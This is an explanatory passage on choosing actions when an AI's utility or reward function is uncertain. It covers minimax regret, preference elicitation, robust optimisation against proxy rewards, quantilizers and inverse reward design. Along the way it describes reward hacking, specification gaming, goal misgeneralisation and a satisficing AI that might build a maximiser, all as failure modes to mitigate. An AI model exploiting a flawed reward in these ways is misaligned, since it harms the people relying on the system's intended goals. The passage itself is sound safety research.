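| | Utility 1 | Utility 2 ÷ 10 | Average | Largest regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 4 | 2.9 | −2 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 10 | 0 |

Averaging and minimax regret now choose A. For averaging, dividing utility 2 by ten has the same effect as lowering its probability from 1/2 to 1/11. The worst-case rule still chooses B here, but it has the further weakness of depending on where each scale has its zero. Subtracting 10 from the original utility 2 gives −30, −5 and −1, and the worst-case rule then chooses C. Averaging and minimax regret would rank the options as before, because the subtraction is a column shift like those in the bank's cost table.

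A single utility function can have any unit and any zero, but several candidate functions need a common scale to be combined. The preferences each candidate represents don't determine that scale, for the same reason that two people's preferences over gambles don't show which of them cares more. Boutilier (2003) warned that decisions based on averaging utility functions are sensitive to how each function is written down, and used the axioms of decision theory to examine when averaging gives sensible results.

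A common proposal is to give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 under every candidate utility function. In the table, B then scores 0.6 and 0.86, and all three rules choose it. But the ranges can mislead, as they did with the car buyer's weights. Nobody would choose an option D worth −90 under utility 1 and 9 under utility 2, since C is at least as good under both. Yet adding D stretches the scale of utility 1 so far that A, B and C score 1, 0.96 and 0.9 on it, and all three rules switch from B to C.

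Other proposals use a fixed point of comparison. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take an existing way of acting, called the reference policy, and scale each candidate so that its values under that policy have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding an option that the reference policy never takes leaves the scales unchanged, but a different reference policy would give different scales. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions comparing each reward with that of some baseline, which gives all the candidates the same zero but not the same unit.

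The soundest scale for comparing candidate utility functions uses something whose value isn't in doubt. The car buyer was unsure how much to value safety, but she could express every candidate in euros. If an extra euro matters equally to her under all of them, their averages and regrets in euros are meaningful. When the value of everything is in doubt, there is no such unit, and choosing a scale means judging how much each candidate should count.

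### Using regret to choose the next question

An adviser who can ask questions can narrow the original list of candidate utility functions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes a four-step procedure that uses regret both to make a recommendation and to choose the next question.

1. For each pair of options, find the candidate utility under which the second beats the first by the most. The difference is the pairwise regret of choosing the first.
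2. For each option, take its largest pairwise regret against any rival.
3. Recommend the option for which this figure is smallest.
4. If the figure is still too large, look at the recommended option and its most threatening rival. Among the uncertain numbers that affect the comparison between them, ask about the one that could reduce the regret most, then return to the first step.

Suppose the car buyer can say only that a safety point is worth between 1,000 and 4,000 euros to her. Choosing A could leave her up to 4,000 euros worse off than choosing B, while choosing B could leave her up to 2,000 worse off than choosing A. The adviser recommends B because this possible loss, called regret, is smaller. The adviser then asks about the midpoint of the range, whether she would pay 2,500 for a safety point. If she says yes, B is certainly better and the regret falls to zero. If she says no, the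 adviser switches to A, with a largest regret of 1,000. Asking about 2,000 instead would have settled the choice either way. Asking about the midpoint is a quick rule for problems with hundreds of uncertain numbers, where the best question is hard to see.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on a car-rental problem with 61 billion possible configurations and 378 numbers in the utility function. With simulated customers, most versions cut the largest possible regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions and computed each new recommendation in about a second. Most questions concerned only a few features of a car at a time, which people find easier than comparing whole cars. Only the versions that also asked about whole cars eliminated the regret. *UCP-Networks* (2013) gives a rule for stopping earlier, which accepts the recommendation once its regret is below a chosen threshold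 or once no question would improve it enough to justify asking.

The main weakness is that the method treats every answer as a firm constraint. A customer who misunderstands one question may rule out their own utility function, and the guarantee then applies to a list that excludes it. Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on simulated customers, who don't misunderstand questions, and left tests with real people for later work. They also suggested using probabilities to choose the questions and regret to make the final decision, which would stop an adviser from wasting questions on unlikely candidates.

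Regret can also help when the specified utility is right but a program learns to pursue something else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. Suppose the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and finding it is worth 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may produce such a mouse. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the mouse will usually fail. But if an adversary picks the training mazes to make the mouse's regret as large as possible, it will pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and running to the corner will score badly.

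They proved that a program within a given distance of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within that distance of the best average on any other mix of the same mazes. In their experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than training on randomly drawn mazes, but still failed in some cases. The proof concerns uncertainty about the maze and assumes that the reward is correct even in rare mazes, so it doesn't cover cases where the designer wrote down the wrong reward. Any guarantee about an objective also applies to a trained program only to the extent that training succeeds. Maier and colleagues list three reasons why it never succeeds completely: the model can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its data are limited, and the search for the best settings stops early.

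### Preparing for the worst candidate

Preference-robust optimisation applies the worst-case rule to a set of utility functions. It finds each act's lowest expected utility under any function in the set, then chooses the act whose lowest value is highest. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) describes two ways to build the set. The analyst can include every function that fits the person's answers to questions about gambles, or start from one plausible function and include every function close to it.

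One objection is that a large set makes the rule far too cautious. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, accept this and try to shrink the set with as few questions as possible. They start with all increasing, concave functions whose slope stays below a set limit and which assign a utility of 0 to the worst amount and 1 to the best. Each round has three steps.

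1. Find the sum of money at which the highest and lowest utilities in the set are furthest apart.
2. Ask the person to choose between that sum for certain and a gamble between the best and worst amounts, with the chance of the best amount set halfway between those two utilities.
3. Discard every function that contradicts the answer.

Suppose the amounts run from 0 to 1,000 euros, and no euro is worth more than four times the average one. Utility is least certain at 250 euros, where it could be anything from 0.25 to 1, so the first question is whether the person prefers 250 euros for certain or a 62.5% chance of 1,000. Either answer halves the range at that point. Chen and colleagues proved that under moderate conditions the set of possible utility functions eventually shrinks to the person's true function. In their numerical tests, it shrank much faster than with three existing methods, including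 one that picks the certain sum at random. They had similar results with a simulated automatic investment adviser. The proof assumes that the person's choices follow expected utility, so it doesn't cover people who don't weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

Caution about the utility function can produce surprising advice about money. Suppose the person has not yet answered any questions and can have either 400 euros for certain or an even chance of 1,000. The gamble has a utility of 0.5 under every function in the set, while the utility of 400 euros could be as low as 0.4. The worst-case rule therefore recommends the gamble, even though every function in the set is risk-averse or risk-neutral. If the person then says they would take the sure 250 in the first question, the utility of 400 euros must be at least 0.7, and the rule recommends the 400 euros instead.

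The trouble again comes from the scale. Fixing the utilities of the best and worst amounts at 1 and 0 gives any gamble between them the same expected utility under every candidate function, so only the other options look uncertain. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) describes an alternative, the cautious expected utility model, which compares worst-case certainty equivalents. These are amounts of money, so they put all the candidate functions on a common scale. A sure 400 is worth 400 under every function, while the gamble could be worth as little as 125, so this rule recommends the sure sum from the start.

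Liu and colleagues apply worst-case choice to an AI system trained on a proxy reward. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They worked out the worst reward in the set for any new policy, and so the least by which the new policy could improve on the old one. In standard deviations of the true reward, this is

$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

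Here $m$ is the improvement in the proxy, in its own standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy departs from the reference. $\chi^2$ is the average of $(r - 1)^2$ over the reference's acts, where $r$ is how often the new policy takes an act divided by how often the reference does.

Suppose the reference policy takes four acts equally often, two with a proxy score of 1 and two with −1, and let $r$ be 0.8. A policy that picks between the two higher-scoring acts with a coin toss has $m=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, so it improves the true reward by at least 0.8. A policy that always takes one of them has the same proxy score but a $\chi^2$ of 3, so its change in true reward is only guaranteed to be at least 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05. The second policy might be worse than the reference because the proxy could be wrong about that act.

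The training program estimates these quantities from its own behaviour and adjusts the policy to raise the guaranteed improvement. Across simulated tasks including traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, the program achieved better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy. It did about as well as that method on the true reward.

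Over-caution is a concern here too. Liu and colleagues reply that a designer who knows which features matter, but not their weights, can restrict the set to weighted sums of those features. Policies trained this way did best when the restriction was correct and did worse when the true reward depended on features outside the list. Nobody knows $r$ in practice, so the team tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The true reward could also be arbitrarily bad for acts that the reference policy never takes, because a correlation measured under that policy doesn't cover them.

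### Maximising less

The methods so far change the utility function, but another approach is to maximise it less hard. Satisficing means accepting any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, rather than looking for the best one. This reduces the search for options that a faulty utility function overrates, but a harmful option can still pass the threshold. An AI system that satisfices might also build a maximiser, because that is an effective way to reach almost any threshold.

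Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact version, the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of acts, such as the things a competent person might do. It ranks these acts by specified utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to acts in that distribution.

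Keeping a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes each act at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $D(a)$ is the original probability of act $a$, $Q(a)$ is its new probability and $h(a)$ is the harm that the specified utility leaves out, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

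Suppose a haulage firm has 1,000 equally likely delivery plans of the kind its experienced planners draw up, with specified utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The plan with the highest specified utility also does 10,000 points of harm not included in that figure.

| Method | Average score | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random ($q=1$) | 500.5 | 10 | 490.5 |
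| Top 10% | 950.5 | 100 | 850.5 |
| Top 1% | 995.5 | 1,000 | −4.5 |
| Maximise | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

If there had been no hidden harm, protecting against it by choosing from the top 10% would have left the firm 49.5 points worse off on average than maximising. The best fraction in this example is about 14%, but finding it requires knowing the average harm in the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. There is no general answer, but the firm could at least look at how often its planners' past schedules had gone badly wrong.

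The bound assumes that $h(a)$ is never negative, meaning that the score can leave out harms but not benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when this assumption fails. If hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only imitating the trusted distribution has any guarantee. That distribution's average hidden effect may be zero because great benefits balance great harms, and the top 10% may contain only the harms. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden losses are not, either imitation or full maximisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. Taylor proved, however, that no method offers a better guarantee than quantilization when hidden effects can only be harmful.

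Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, using recorded human play as the trusted distribution. In each game, a program trained to maximise a faulty score did well on that score but badly on the true one, where the quantilizers beat it. A quantilizer that copied only the top 1% of the recorded play was much better at making a one-legged robot hop than a program that imitated all the play, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. The programs learned from limited samples of play and copied them imperfectly, so they weren't exact quantilizers.

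MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the method's known weaknesses. One reason may be that the effects of successive choices multiply. A program that picks from the top 10% at each of three steps can make a particular sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Choosing among whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans. MIRI also replies that a quantilizer would rarely build a maximiser if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution. All these replies rely on that distribution being good. The distribution also limits what a quantilizer can achieve, since it can't select a plan that no planner would draw up.

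### Reading the written utility as evidence

A faulty utility function still reveals something about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. This depends on the assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. A program can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible intended reward, given the one it received.

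Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot in a city with lawns but no ice. The reward subtracts 1 point for each minute and 5 for crossing a lawn, and has no term for ice. The robot is unsure whether the designer minds it crossing lawns. If designers write the rule that works better in their own city 90% of the time, a designer who minds would include the lawn penalty with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't would with probability 0.1. Starting from even odds, the robot should conclude that the designer probably minds, with probability 0.9. But in a city without ice, every rule about ice leads to the same behaviour, so the missing ice penalty should leave the robot as unsure whether ice is harmful as it was before.

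Later the robot works in a colder city, where crossing a frozen pond would save 5 minutes. It would cross if it maximised the written reward. Suppose it considers values of −100, −10 and 0 for crossing ice equally likely. The average is about −37, so applying MEU to its beliefs about the reward is enough to send it round the pond. If the possible values were −10, 0 and 10, the average would be zero and the robot would cross to save time. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore combines the inference with risk-averse planning, which steers away from states whose reward is very uncertain. With the second set of values, a robot that maximises the worst case would avoid the pond, because crossing could be worth as little as −10 + 5 = −5 compared with going round.

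Such a robot would also avoid new things that its designer would like, such as a newly built cycle path, just as it avoids ice. The best solution is to let the robot ask its designer. One question about ice would settle what the written reward left unspecified, and the methods for choosing questions apply here too. A robot that can't reach its designer has to choose between caution and averaging, and the better choice depends on how much worse an unfamiliar surface could plausibly be than the long way round.

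A harder problem is that the inference relies on a prior over possible rewards and on the designer having chosen well in the original city. If the designer never checked how the robot behaved there, even the lawn penalty is weak evidence. If the robot's list of possible rewards has no entry for ice, because its sensors classify ice as water or its model has no such category, it can't be uncertain about ice and will cross it, just as it would if it maximised the written reward.
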